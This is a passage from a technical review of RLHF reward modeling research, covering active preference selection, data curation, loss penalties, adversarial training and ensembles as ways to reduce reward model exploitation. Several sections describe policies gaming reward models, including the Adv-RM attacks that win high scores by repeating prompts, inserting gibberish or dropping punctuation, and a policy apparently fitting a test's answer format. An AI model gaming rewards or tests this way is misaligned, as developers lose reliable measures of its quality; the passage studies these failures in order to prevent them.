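- Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 labels. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the rater compares two of them picked at random.
- Information-directed exploration is online RLHF with a rule for picking the two responses.

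The rule needs an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues added 200 small networks to the reward model, which increased its parameter count by less than 5%. These networks form an ensemble of 100 members, each of which gives its own score. Each member has one random network that never changes and one that is trained on the labels, and it adds their outputs to the reward model's main score. With training, the members give similar scores to responses like those already compared, while the random networks keep their scores different on other responses.

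Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every member of the ensemble predicts the probability that the first response wins, and the rater gets the pair for which these predictions vary most. The variance is 0.16 if half the members predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and zero if they all predict 0.5. The rule therefore skips pairs that the members agree are evenly matched, even though the reward model is most uncertain about the winner of those pairs. When one prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the rule ranked the pair "positive" and "Neutral" above the pair "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

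Online training had a problem of its own. After a certain number of batches, the policy's performance collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy limited the damage but gave worse results. Asghari and colleagues solved this by adding a small positive constant ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the signal that trains the policy:

signal for a response = p − 1/2 + ε

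Here p is the reward model's probability that the response beats the other one in its pair. Suppose p is 0.8 for the better response. Without the nudge, training pushes that response up with a strength of 0.3 and the worse one down equally. With the nudge and an ε of 0.05 (an invented value), the strengths are 0.35 and 0.25. One possible reason the nudge helps is that it weakens the downward push. Pushing a response down frees probability for other text, including text that the policy would rarely write and the reward model has never scored.

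Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Online methods that trained the policy on preferences without a reward model improved only somewhat on offline RLHF.

### How far to trust the tenfold gain

A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback supplied all the labels in this experiment, in place of human raters. It scored both responses in each pair and drew a winner at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. The same simulated rater also produced the win rates by comparing each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts with the starting policy's.

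The simulated rater therefore serves as a gold reward model, and the steady improvement is evidence that the policy got better by the rater's standard. But the win rate would also have risen if the policy had learned to exploit the rater's errors. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading win rates can be. With a small reward model as judge, some of the policies in that study reached win rates above 90% while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. The Gemini rater is much larger and probably harder to exploit, but Asghari and colleagues report no second judge.

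The simulated rater is also easier to learn from than a crowd of people, because its choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

The tenfold gain can't all be attributed to exploration either, because the offline runs also had no nudge and used fewer pairs of responses in each policy update. The gain is for the complete method, which requires extra computation because the policy generates 16 responses for every label.

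Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would do the work of a billion offline ones, a thousandfold gain. For each method, they fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the exploration curve by a factor of 5 and the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. Over such a distance, small errors matter. If the offline curve's b were 10% larger and its value at 200,000 labels the same, the projected gain would be about 460 instead of 1,000. The formula also assumes that both methods eventually win every comparison. If exploration leveled off at a win rate of 90%, say, the gain would stop growing as the formula predicts. The tenfold figure is a measurement, and the thousandfold one is a guess about data that nobody has collected.

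### Does active selection work elsewhere?

Choosing which pairs to label is called active learning, and its record is mixed. Much depends on what the selection rule looks for.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many rules waste labels on pairs whose order is already clear. Suppose a reward model estimates one score gap as 3, give or take 2, and another as 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but the gap is almost certainly positive. The second could have either sign. Their rule queries the pair with the largest value of

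margin of error − |estimated gap|

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

They prove that this can save many labels. Suppose there are d pairs with unrelated features, and all the gaps are 1 except one small gap, ε. A rule that uses only the margin of error keeps labeling every pair until it has settled the hardest one, which takes about d/ε² labels. Their rule takes about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and theirs needs 200, leaving out constants and logarithms.

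The rule gave higher held-out accuracy than random selection and four other methods on Anthropic's human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. The resulting reward models also chose better responses in best-of-8 sampling, as scored by two larger reward models, though some of the differences were within the noise. Zhao and Jun trained only the final layer of each reward model and did not train a policy, so the improvements they show are in ranking and selection.

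Oh and colleagues trained policies with an online version of direct preference optimization and found almost no benefit from active selection. Their rule picked the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then the pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward. Across models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, it did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

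Selecting the pairs did make one fragile model more stable. When the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained for harmlessness against the small reward model, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 points with selected ones. The average for random pairs reflects a few runs that collapsed, so this is some evidence, though weak, that selection can limit the damage from a poor reward model.

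These results conflict with the DeepMind experiment less than they seem to, because Oh and colleagues selected pairs with wide gaps rather than pairs on which an ensemble disagreed. They also trained without a separate reward model, an approach Asghari and colleagues found uncompetitive too. The quality of the uncertainty estimate also matters. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), active selection clearly beat random selection at predicting preferences when an ensemble estimated the uncertainty, but not when the estimate came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network. In the simulations in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026), several established selection rules sometimes did worse than random selection, although a new rule often did much better.

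A sensible rule for choosing comparisons can still fail if it pairs the wrong responses. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyzes methods that favor responses whose reward is uncertain but might be high. In its example, the policy comes to favor two bad responses because nobody has compared them with the good one. It then samples both sides of each comparison from the bad pair, so the labels don't correct the mistake. With probability at least 0.16, this lasts for exp(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the highest possible reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If R/β is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and they prove that this avoids the exponential delay. Their guarantee applies to the policy itself, but only in a bandit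 without prompts or a neural network.

### Learning from the strength of a preference

A label records which response won but almost nothing about how clearly it won. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of this information from signals such as how long the annotator took or how many annotators agreed. These signals are hard to compare across the whole dataset, for example because some annotators work faster than others. ResponseRank therefore groups comparisons, such as by annotator, and uses only how the signals rank within each group.

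Suppose a group contains two comparisons, and the first preference appears stronger. Let s₁ and s₂ be the reward model's score gaps, preferred minus rejected. The loss is the negative logarithm of

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) · exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

The first factor is the probability of ranking the stronger preference at the top, and the second is the probability of ranking the other one above a fixed score of zero. If the gap is 2 for the stronger preference and 1 for the other, the loss is 0.72. Swapping the gaps raises the loss to 1.53, so training widens the gap for the stronger preference. The pairwise logistic loss is 0.44 in both cases. In a group with only one comparison, the two losses are identical.

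On synthetic data with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of the standard loss with 61% to 83% of the comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues then trained reward models on MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair. When ResponseRank used agreement among the four as its signal, it scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2 than the standard loss, and it matched the standard loss's score with about 30% fewer pairs.

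Other signals were less useful. Annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time didn't help, perhaps because MultiPref's annotators also had to give reasons for their choices, which took time unrelated to the strength of the preference. Even random strength rankings improved accuracy on MultiPref's test pairs, though not on RewardBench 2, so part of the benefit on MultiPref came from less overfitting.

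ResponseRank needs fewer pairs but not necessarily fewer labels, because agreement can be measured only when several people judge the same pair. A developer who would otherwise collect one label per pair would need 2.8 times as many labels to collect four for each of 70% of the pairs. ResponseRank is therefore most useful for datasets that already have repeated labels.

For language models, these results show only that the reward models rank responses better. Kaufmann and colleagues trained policies on simulated robots and a driving task, where ResponseRank generally helped, but the differences were often within the noise. They did not test whether stronger optimization would exploit the reward models.

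### Building pairs from the best of N

Developers often build a preference pair by sampling N responses and pairing the best with one of the others. A larger N gives a better preferred response, but *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that it doesn't always give a better reward model.

Let F be the share of the sampling model's responses that are no better than a given response. That response is the best of N only if the other N − 1 samples are worse, so it appears among the winners about N · F^(N−1) times as often as among ordinary samples. If developers draw the rejected response independently, the score that minimizes the pairwise logistic loss is the logarithm of this ratio:

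score = (N − 1) · log F + constant

The ranking is correct, but the score measures a response's rank among the model's samples rather than its quality. The score gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 45th is 0.69 when N is 2 and 10.4 when N is 16. For policy training, multiplying every gap by 15 has the same effect as dividing the strength of the KL penalty by 15, so a developer who increased N without adjusting the penalty could optimize much harder than intended. In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same N samples, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned gaps then approach the same values as N grows.

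A larger N widens margins, which makes the order easier to learn. It also lowers connectivity, because most comparisons involve a top response and few involve two middling ones. In synthetic tests, a large N was better when pairs were scarce. From 8,192 pairs on, an N of 2 did at least as well as any larger N, and at 131,072 pairs, accuracy was up to 10 points higher with an N of 2 than with an N of 8.

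With real prompts from UltraFeedback, a small N matched the accuracy of a larger N when there were more training pairs, but did not exceed it. Training on 2,048 pairs with an N of 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with an N of 2, so the larger N needed a quarter of the pairs but twice as many generated responses.

Whether this saves human effort depends on how people find the best response. A knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, not "at most log₂ N" as Pukdee and colleagues state, which is the number of rounds. With N = 16, the 2,048 pairs would need 30,720 comparisons, most of which would go unused as labels, compared with 8,192 for the other dataset. The larger N saves effort only if picking the best of 16 takes less work than four ordinary comparisons, which is plausible for images but unlikely for long answers.

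The choice of sampling model also matters, because the gap between two responses widens when more of the samples fall between them in quality. For a safety dataset, Pukdee and colleagues found that adding low-scoring responses to the samples improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Mediocre responses fall between harmful and acceptable ones, the range where a safety reward model's accuracy matters most.

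All these experiments measure ranking accuracy against a reference, which was a constructed reward function in the synthetic tests and an existing reward model in the UltraFeedback tests. Pukdee and colleagues leave the effect on policies to future work.

### Removing pairs with small score gaps

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) discarded pairs after people had labeled them. They trained a reward model on about 120,000 human comparisons, calculated the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the widest gaps. They then trained policies with PPO and used GPT-4 to compare the policies' responses with the preferred responses in the test data.

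| Policy | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, best random subset | Win rate, best filtered subset | Share of pairs kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

This is evidence that the policies are better, as judged by a model that was not used to train the reward model. Each win rate comes from 512 prompts and has a standard error of up to about 2 percentage points. Lin and colleagues also picked the best of several subset sizes after seeing the results, which makes both kinds of subset look somewhat better than they are.

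The filtered reward models were no more accurate on held-out pairs, so the policies must have improved for another reason. One possible reason is label noise. When GPT-4 relabeled a sample of the pairs, it agreed with the original labels 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps, but less than half the time in the fifth with the narrowest. Another possible reason is that the filtered reward models gave more widely separated scores, which Razin and colleagues found speeds up policy training.

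Filtering seems to conflict with Zhao and Jun's advice to ask about undecided pairs. Close pairs would be more informative if labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, but a single label on a close pair is nearly random, and carelessness or bias can easily decide it. Lin and colleagues found that filtering too heavily also hurt, probably because the remaining pairs covered too narrow a range of preferences. Their method doesn't reduce the number of labels developers must buy, because the first reward model needs all of them.

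### Careful curation or more pairs

The Skywork team had 40 million public preference pairs, far more than it could check by hand. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how the team turned them into the 26 million pairs it used to train its reward models.

In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run before judging it. The team then tested a reward model on these pairs and retrieved similar unchecked pairs, taking more where the model did worse. They retrieved 8 for each pair where the model chose the wrong answer, and about 8 · (1 − p) where it gave the correct answer a probability p above one half. Language models labeled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language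 models filtered the remaining millions of pairs without further human work.

An experiment with an early version of the dataset separated the effects of data quality and quantity. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial seed data did not improve the model's score, while adding curated pairs kept raising it. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of that version, outscored the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The two models also differed in other ways, so curation may not account for all of the improvement.

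For a developer with a fixed budget, the most useful result is that human labels improve a reward model more when annotators have better instructions and tools. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points from a baseline of 71.0. The gain was 1.1 points when the same annotators also had a description of the task and what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points under the full protocol, which included search and other tools. In a separate test, filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points. An annotator who can check a claim gives a label that depends more on quality and less on how convincing the response sounds.

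Most of this evidence concerns ranking, but some of it is relevant to exploitation. The best model trained on the 26 million pairs scored 86.5% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and 97.0% on the Easy ones. A policy would therefore gain less from formatting and length alone. On five best-of-N tasks with objectively correct answers, results kept improving as N grew for every model except the 1.7-billion-parameter one, which faltered on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Best-of-N applies less optimization pressure than a long PPO run, so these tests can't show how well the models would resist exploitation during such a run.

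## Which changes to reward model training make it harder to exploit?

A reward model trained on better labels can still give high scores for the wrong reasons, so researchers have also changed other parts of its training. Some add a penalty to the loss, some restructure the network, and some add artificial pairs to the data. The most convincing test of such a change is to optimize a policy against the new reward model and measure the policy's quality by another standard; higher benchmark accuracy is weaker evidence.

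### Penalizing extreme scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that when a network keeps widening its score gaps, most of the growth is in its internal states rather than its final weights. They write a response's score as

score = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

where w is the vector of final weights, h is the internal state for the response, ‖·‖ is a vector's length, and ψ is the angle between the two vectors. After training, ‖w‖ was still close to its initial value of 1. The distance between the internal states for preferred and rejected responses had grown, and it varied more from pair to pair. Hong and colleagues argue that this spread makes scores unreliable on unfamiliar responses. They try to limit it with an extra term:

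loss = pairwise logistic loss + λ · (average score in the batch)²

They explain that the term restrains extreme scores, and they give it a gradient proportional to each response's own score. But that is the gradient of a different penalty, on the average of the squared scores. The formula above squares the average score instead, so its gradient is the same for every response in a batch and proportional to the batch average. Scores of 50, 50, −50 and −50 therefore incur no penalty, while scores of 6, 4, 6 and 4 incur a penalty of 25λ.

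The spread of ‖h‖ did shrink in their experiments, perhaps because the term centers the scores. Scores of 1 and −1 have the same gap as scores of 6 and 4, but they allow a smaller ‖h‖, because with ‖w‖ near 1, ‖h‖ must be at least as large as the score's absolute value. Eisenstein and colleagues' earlier penalty centers each pair separately, whereas this one centers only the batch as a whole.

To test the term, Hong and colleagues had an existing reward model, the gold model, label about 51,000 training pairs, with responses from 17 language models. On new prompts, a reward model trained with the standard loss had a rank correlation of 0.705 with the gold model. The correlation fell to 0.587 when the responses also came from four new language models. Reward models trained with the extra term agreed best with the gold model in every test condition. A hinge loss, which stops widening a gap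 once it reaches a set margin, sometimes beat the standard loss too. Dividing the gap by the size of the two scores did worse in every condition, so the size of a score evidently contains useful information.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. The gold reward leveled off in the second half of training with the standard reward model but kept rising with the extra term.

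In a larger experiment, Hong and colleagues used the term to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the 80,000 pairs used to train Skywork's 2024 model, then compared the two models on RM-Bench. In the benchmark's Hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's version) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
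| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The reward model became less sensitive to style but no better at recognizing right answers when the styles matched. That could still help a policy, because optimization exploits style. A policy trained with λ = 0.001 wrote answers 39% shorter than one trained with Skywork's version. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the policy trained with Skywork's version. Hong and colleagues present this difference of 0.6 percentage points as a 7% gain, but it is too small to mean much.

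*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* limits the gap itself. Its reward model reads example preferences in its prompt and estimates a distribution over the probability that one response wins. A penalty of strength λ pulls this distribution towards a uniform one. With one example in the prompt, the loss is lowest at a gap of

log(1 + 1/λ)

which is 2.4 for λ = 0.1 and 0.69 for λ = 1. This target is the same for every pair, whether the winner is better or merely longer.

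Keeping the reward gap finite is probably not enough by itself. Label smoothing also keeps it finite, by setting the target probability slightly below 1, but Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) found in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* that it didn't consistently improve accuracy over the standard loss.

### Keeping the language-modeling objective

Yang and colleagues see the source of the trouble in how training starts. The new scoring layer begins with random weights. As the network adapts to this layer, it can lose features that it learned from large amounts of text and would need for judging unfamiliar responses. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the layer that predicts the next word alongside the new one and train both:

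loss = (1 − α) · pairwise logistic loss + α · text loss

In the simplest version, the text loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred response. Both layers take the same internal states as input, so those states must remain useful for generating text.

The idea came from a game in which the reward model learns to predict preferences while a policy is trained to maximize its score under a KL penalty. Solving for the best policy produces text losses like the one above. But in the game, the reward determines the policy exactly. Yang and colleagues loosen that connection by giving the two layers separate weights, so the game motivates their method but doesn't guarantee that it resists exploitation.

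The method greatly reduced the data needed to train reward models from Gemma 2B, a small language model. With 40,000 pairs, accuracy was 71.5% on held-out pairs from the same collection, close to the 72.1% that the standard loss reached with 400,000. On two unfamiliar test sets, models trained on the smaller dataset with the text loss scored higher than those trained on the larger one without it, with 78.7% against 73.4% on the first and 73.0% against 71.2% on the second. Freezing the pretrained network and training only a new output layer did worse than the standard loss, so the features have to adapt to the task, but only to a limited degree.

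Yang and colleagues also tested how well their reward model held up under optimization, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label 20,000 pairs. In best-of-405 sampling, the gold reward rose by about 1.5 with their 7-billion-parameter reward model and by 0.5 with the standard one. During one pass of PPO, the gold reward soon fell with the standard loss and the other methods they tried, but kept rising with their method. When they reversed a quarter of the training labels, the gold reward with their method still reached more than 1.0 without a marked decline.

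The gold model and the larger reward models all started from versions of Mistral 7B, so the gold model may have missed errors it shared with them. People didn't judge the policies.

### Separating quality from spurious features

Another approach is to change how the network computes the score, so that length or style has less influence on it. ODIN (2024) uses two output layers that take the same internal states as input. Training makes the first layer's scores correlate with length and keeps the second layer's scores uncorrelated with it. Developers discard the first layer before optimizing the policy.

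ODIN can handle length because developers can count words, but they would need another way to measure flattery or false confidence. The method may also remove some real information. If complete answers to hard questions tend to be longer, a perfect measure of quality would correlate with length, and forcing that correlation to zero would distort the measure.

InfoRM, also from 2024, doesn't require developers to name a feature. It uses an information bottleneck, which compresses the response into a representation that training rewards for predicting the label and penalizes for retaining anything else about the response. This should discard details unrelated to preference, but it may keep spurious features that help predict the label. For example, if the longer response wins 70% of the time, knowing which one is longer provides 0.12 bits about the label, so training can favor keeping length.

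Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the score from 1,024 factors:

score = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄

Here θ measures how strongly a factor is present in a response, and Φ is the factor's weight, which is the same for all responses. Neither can be negative. The model learns a probability distribution for each θ and Φ, and a penalty pushes most of their values toward zero. This is meant to let a few meaningful factors determine the score while spurious ones receive almost no weight.

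The loss does not identify which factors are spurious, though. One of the 20 factors with the highest weights was most active on a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. GPT-5, which Duan and colleagues used to interpret the factors, described it as a sign of mishandled safety and low-quality replies. Because no factor can lower a score, this one adds about 0.03 to the refusal's score (an activation of 0.97 times a weight of 0.030). The model can rank a helpful answer higher only if other factors add more to that answer's score.

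Duan and colleagues compared several methods on two generations of Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters. All the reward models in this table learned from 40,000 preference pairs. HHH-Alignment, one of the two unfamiliar test sets that Yang and colleagues used, covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Base model | Method | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
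| Gemma | Standard loss | 68.8% | 70.3% | 64.5% |
| Gemma | Added text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 66.8% |
| Gemma | InfoRM | 71.6% | 83.9% | 71.2% |
| Gemma | Non-negative factors | 74.2% | 83.6% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2 | Standard loss | 74.5% | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Gemma 2 | Added text loss | 75.8% | 85.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemma 2 | InfoRM | 73.9% | 83.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 2 | Non-negative factors | 77.2% | 87.8% | 79.7% |

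Switching from Gemma to Gemma 2 while keeping the standard loss raised accuracy at least as much as any of the methods did on Gemma. The methods also helped less on Gemma 2. On HHH-Alignment, for example, the text loss added 8.4 points for Gemma and 1.3 for Gemma 2.

The factor model did particularly well with little data. Trained on 1,000 pairs, it matched the RewardBench accuracy of a standard reward model trained on 20,000. However, the learning rate Duan and colleagues list for the factor model is five times that of the baselines, so some of its advantage may come from faster learning, which matters most when there are few pairs.

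The evidence that the factors remove length bias is mixed. On RM-Bench's Hard responses, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 with the standard loss to 0.123 with the factors. But accuracy on the Hard comparisons rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, so the model still scored the elaborate wrong answer higher in almost two thirds of them. The correlation appears to pool responses to many prompts, so it could fall without changing which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. Nearly all of the improvement in the overall RM-Bench score came from safety prompts.

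In best-of-N sampling, heavy selection lowered the gold reward with the standard loss but not with the factor model. Duan and colleagues also trained two 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO, for one pass over 20,000 prompts, and tested them on eight benchmarks. One policy's average score rose from 67.5 to 75.0. Almost all of this gain came from two benchmarks, including the trivia test TriviaQA, where the score rose from 33 to 72. Training on a preference reward is unlikely to have taught the policy that many facts, so it may have learned to give answers in a form that the test accepts. The other policy's average rose only from 62.1 to 62.3, and four of the five other reward modeling methods in the comparison did better.

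Two experts then judged answers to 50 prompts without knowing which policy wrote them. They preferred the first policy's answers 51% of the time and those of its untrained version 31% of the time. This is the only direct human judgment of a policy in these studies. It shows that the reward was useful, but not that it was harder to exploit than a standard one, because neither expert saw answers from a policy trained with the standard loss.

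### Adding pairs that break the shortcut

Developers can also add training pairs in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the winner, without changing the loss or the network. RRM, a 2024 method, does this by reusing responses, comparing those for one prompt with random ones for other prompts, according to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025). If the question is about tax, a plain answer about tax should beat a polished, detailed answer about gardening. The off-topic answer can be as long and well formatted as the on-topic one, so length and formatting don't predict which one wins. No one has to label the new pairs or list the spurious features, provided that those features don't depend on the prompt.

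The logistic loss limits how long such pairs help. Each pair's gradient shrinks as the score gap grows, and off-topic answers are easy to recognize. Once the reward model scores every off-topic answer very low, the added pairs barely affect the weight of length, and the original pairs determine it again. In the example where the longer response wins 70% of the time, the weight would move back towards 0.85. Labeling pairs of two off-topic answers as ties would avoid this, because both answers are equally irrelevant and the model can lower its loss only by giving length less weight. These pairs work like the ties that Moya and colleagues propose.

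Crome, a method from 2025, makes more targeted pairs by having a language model rewrite responses. Some rewrites damage or improve one real quality, such as factual accuracy, to train the reward model to detect the change. Other pairs differ mainly in style, and training treats them as ties. These pairs stay difficult for longer than off-topic ones because both answers address the question. But their usefulness depends on how well the language model identifies quality. If it treats a confident tone as part of a good answer, the new pairs will strengthen that bias.

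### Training on responses that fool the reward model

RRM and Crome add pairs that might correct an error. Bukharin and colleagues instead search for responses that a particular reward model gets wrong. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate policy to attack the reward model, using a second reward model as a check. Let r₁ be the target's score and r₂ the second model's, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacking policy earns

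r₁ − λ · r₂

if r₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the prompt, and much less otherwise. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, a response that the two models score at 1 and −2 earns 21, while one that they score at 2 and 1 earns −8. The attacker therefore looks for text that the target scores above average and the second model scores very low.

They keep only attacks on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, and pair each with an ordinary response that scores above average, labeling the ordinary response as preferred. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer works.

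Attacks exposed strange errors in three leading public reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. One model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. People judged the attacking response to be the worse one in 79% to 100% of the pairs they checked. For one of the models, people did so in 83% of cases, but Llama 405B, used as a judge, did so in only 24%. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so developers would have to search for attacks on each new reward model.

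Ordinary policy training doesn't usually produce such responses. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the optimal time and found that it mostly wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. In their experiment with a gold model, about 8% of these answers counted as successful attacks, compared with nearly 100% for Adv-RM. Adv-RM therefore corrects much cruder errors than those policies usually exploit, and it isn't obvious that correcting them should help.

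Adv-RM helped in two experiments with 8-billion-parameter policies. In the first, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. Policies trained against the corrected reward model reached a slightly higher gold reward and lost little of it afterwards, and their answers didn't grow much longer. In the second, the reward models were trained on HelpSteer2 preference data, and two LLM judges and another reward model assessed the policies on 128 prompts. Policies trained with Adv-RM kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with the standard loss. RRM also did well, but less steadily.

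Adv-RM can't find errors that both reward models make. In the gold-model experiment, the two models differed only in the order of their training data, so they would have learned the same length bias from it. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the trained policies worse, probably because the attacks resembled one another and the reward model overfitted to them.

### Accuracy, cost and longer optimization

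None of these methods has to reduce ordinary accuracy by much. The table compares each one with the standard loss on the strongest model for which its paper reports a benchmark average.

| Method | Benchmark | Standard | Changed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on batch average | RM-Bench | 70.1% | 70.2% | Almost none |
| Added text loss | RewardBench | 84.7% | 87.0% | A second loss on the same network |
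| Non-negative factors | RewardBench | 93.1% | 93.6% | 1.3% more training time |
| Adv-RM | RewardBench | 83.3% | 84.0% | 3 times the computation of standard RLHF |

Average accuracy can hide a loss in one category. Adv-RM, for example, lowered accuracy on simple chat comparisons from 97.2% to 96.1% but raised it on difficult ones from 61.2% to 64.0%.

By design, ODIN corrects only for length, RRM only for features that don't depend on the prompt, and Adv-RM only for errors that a second reward model doesn't share. The added text loss and the factor model aren't restricted in this way, but developers can't be sure which flaws they will fix. In Duan and colleagues' tests, adding the text loss raised accuracy on most benchmarks but lowered it from 33.6% to 32.0% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, so a reward model can generalize better and still depend just as much on style.

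The gains from different methods don't necessarily add up when the methods are combined. When Duan and colleagues used the text loss together with their factors, the results were about the same as with the factors alone. Adv-RM and RRM address errors that are more clearly different, and Bukharin and colleagues suggest using both but did not test the combination.

Better training data may matter more than any of these changes. On RM-Bench, the best model trained on Skywork's 26 million curated pairs beat all of Hong and colleagues' models on both the Hard and Easy comparisons, by a wide margin on the Hard ones. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but none of the modified losses improved both scores by that much.

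The least certain part of the evidence is how long the gains last. Yang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues each trained policies for a single pass over about 20,000 prompts, and Hong and colleagues' gold reward was still rising when their run ended. These experiments show that quality declines later or more slowly than with the standard loss, but not that it never declines. None of the studies fitted Gao and colleagues' curves to find where the new peak would be.

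Adv-RM comes closest to testing longer optimization, since its developers kept training past the point where the standard reward model failed. In the gold-model experiment, it only slightly raised the best quality a policy reached and mainly prevented the later decline. A developer who could measure true quality throughout training would stop at the peak and gain little from the extra computation. Most developers can't measure quality that closely, so a slower decline gives them more room for error in deciding when to stop.

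## What can be done while the policy is being trained?

Developers can also accept that the reward model has flaws and change how policy training uses its scores. Most methods they have tried delay the decline in quality rather than prevent it.

### Scoring with several reward models

Ensembles of reward models can help to choose which pairs to label, and they can also make the reward itself more cautious. If several models disagree about a response, at least one of them must be wrong, so training can give that response less than their average score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores. One is the mean and another is the minimum. The third is

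mean − λ · variance of the scores

where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. The table applies these rules to invented scores from five models, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| B | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.5, 6.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.18 |

One model greatly overrates B, which is enough for the mean to favor it over A. The other two rules favor A.

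Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In their main experiment, they trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on the same labels, varying only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In one version, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

In best-of-12,500 sampling, the ensembles reached a gold reward about 30% higher than a single proxy when the labels were clean, and up to 75% higher when they were noisy. There was no overoptimization with the minimum or the penalized mean, but there was with the plain mean when the labels were noisy.

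Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop it, which noticeably lowered the gold reward. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only by about 20% when it optimized the penalized mean. The plain mean evidently let the policy move towards responses that some of the models scored too highly.

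### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues studied ensembles at about the same time, using human labels, and were less optimistic. Some of their five-member ensembles came from a single pretrained language model, as in the other experiment. Others came from five separately pretrained language models, which gave the members more varied errors. In best-of-N sampling on a summarization task, responses chosen by the more varied ensemble beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the less varied ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. The rule for combining scores made little difference, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was generally worse.

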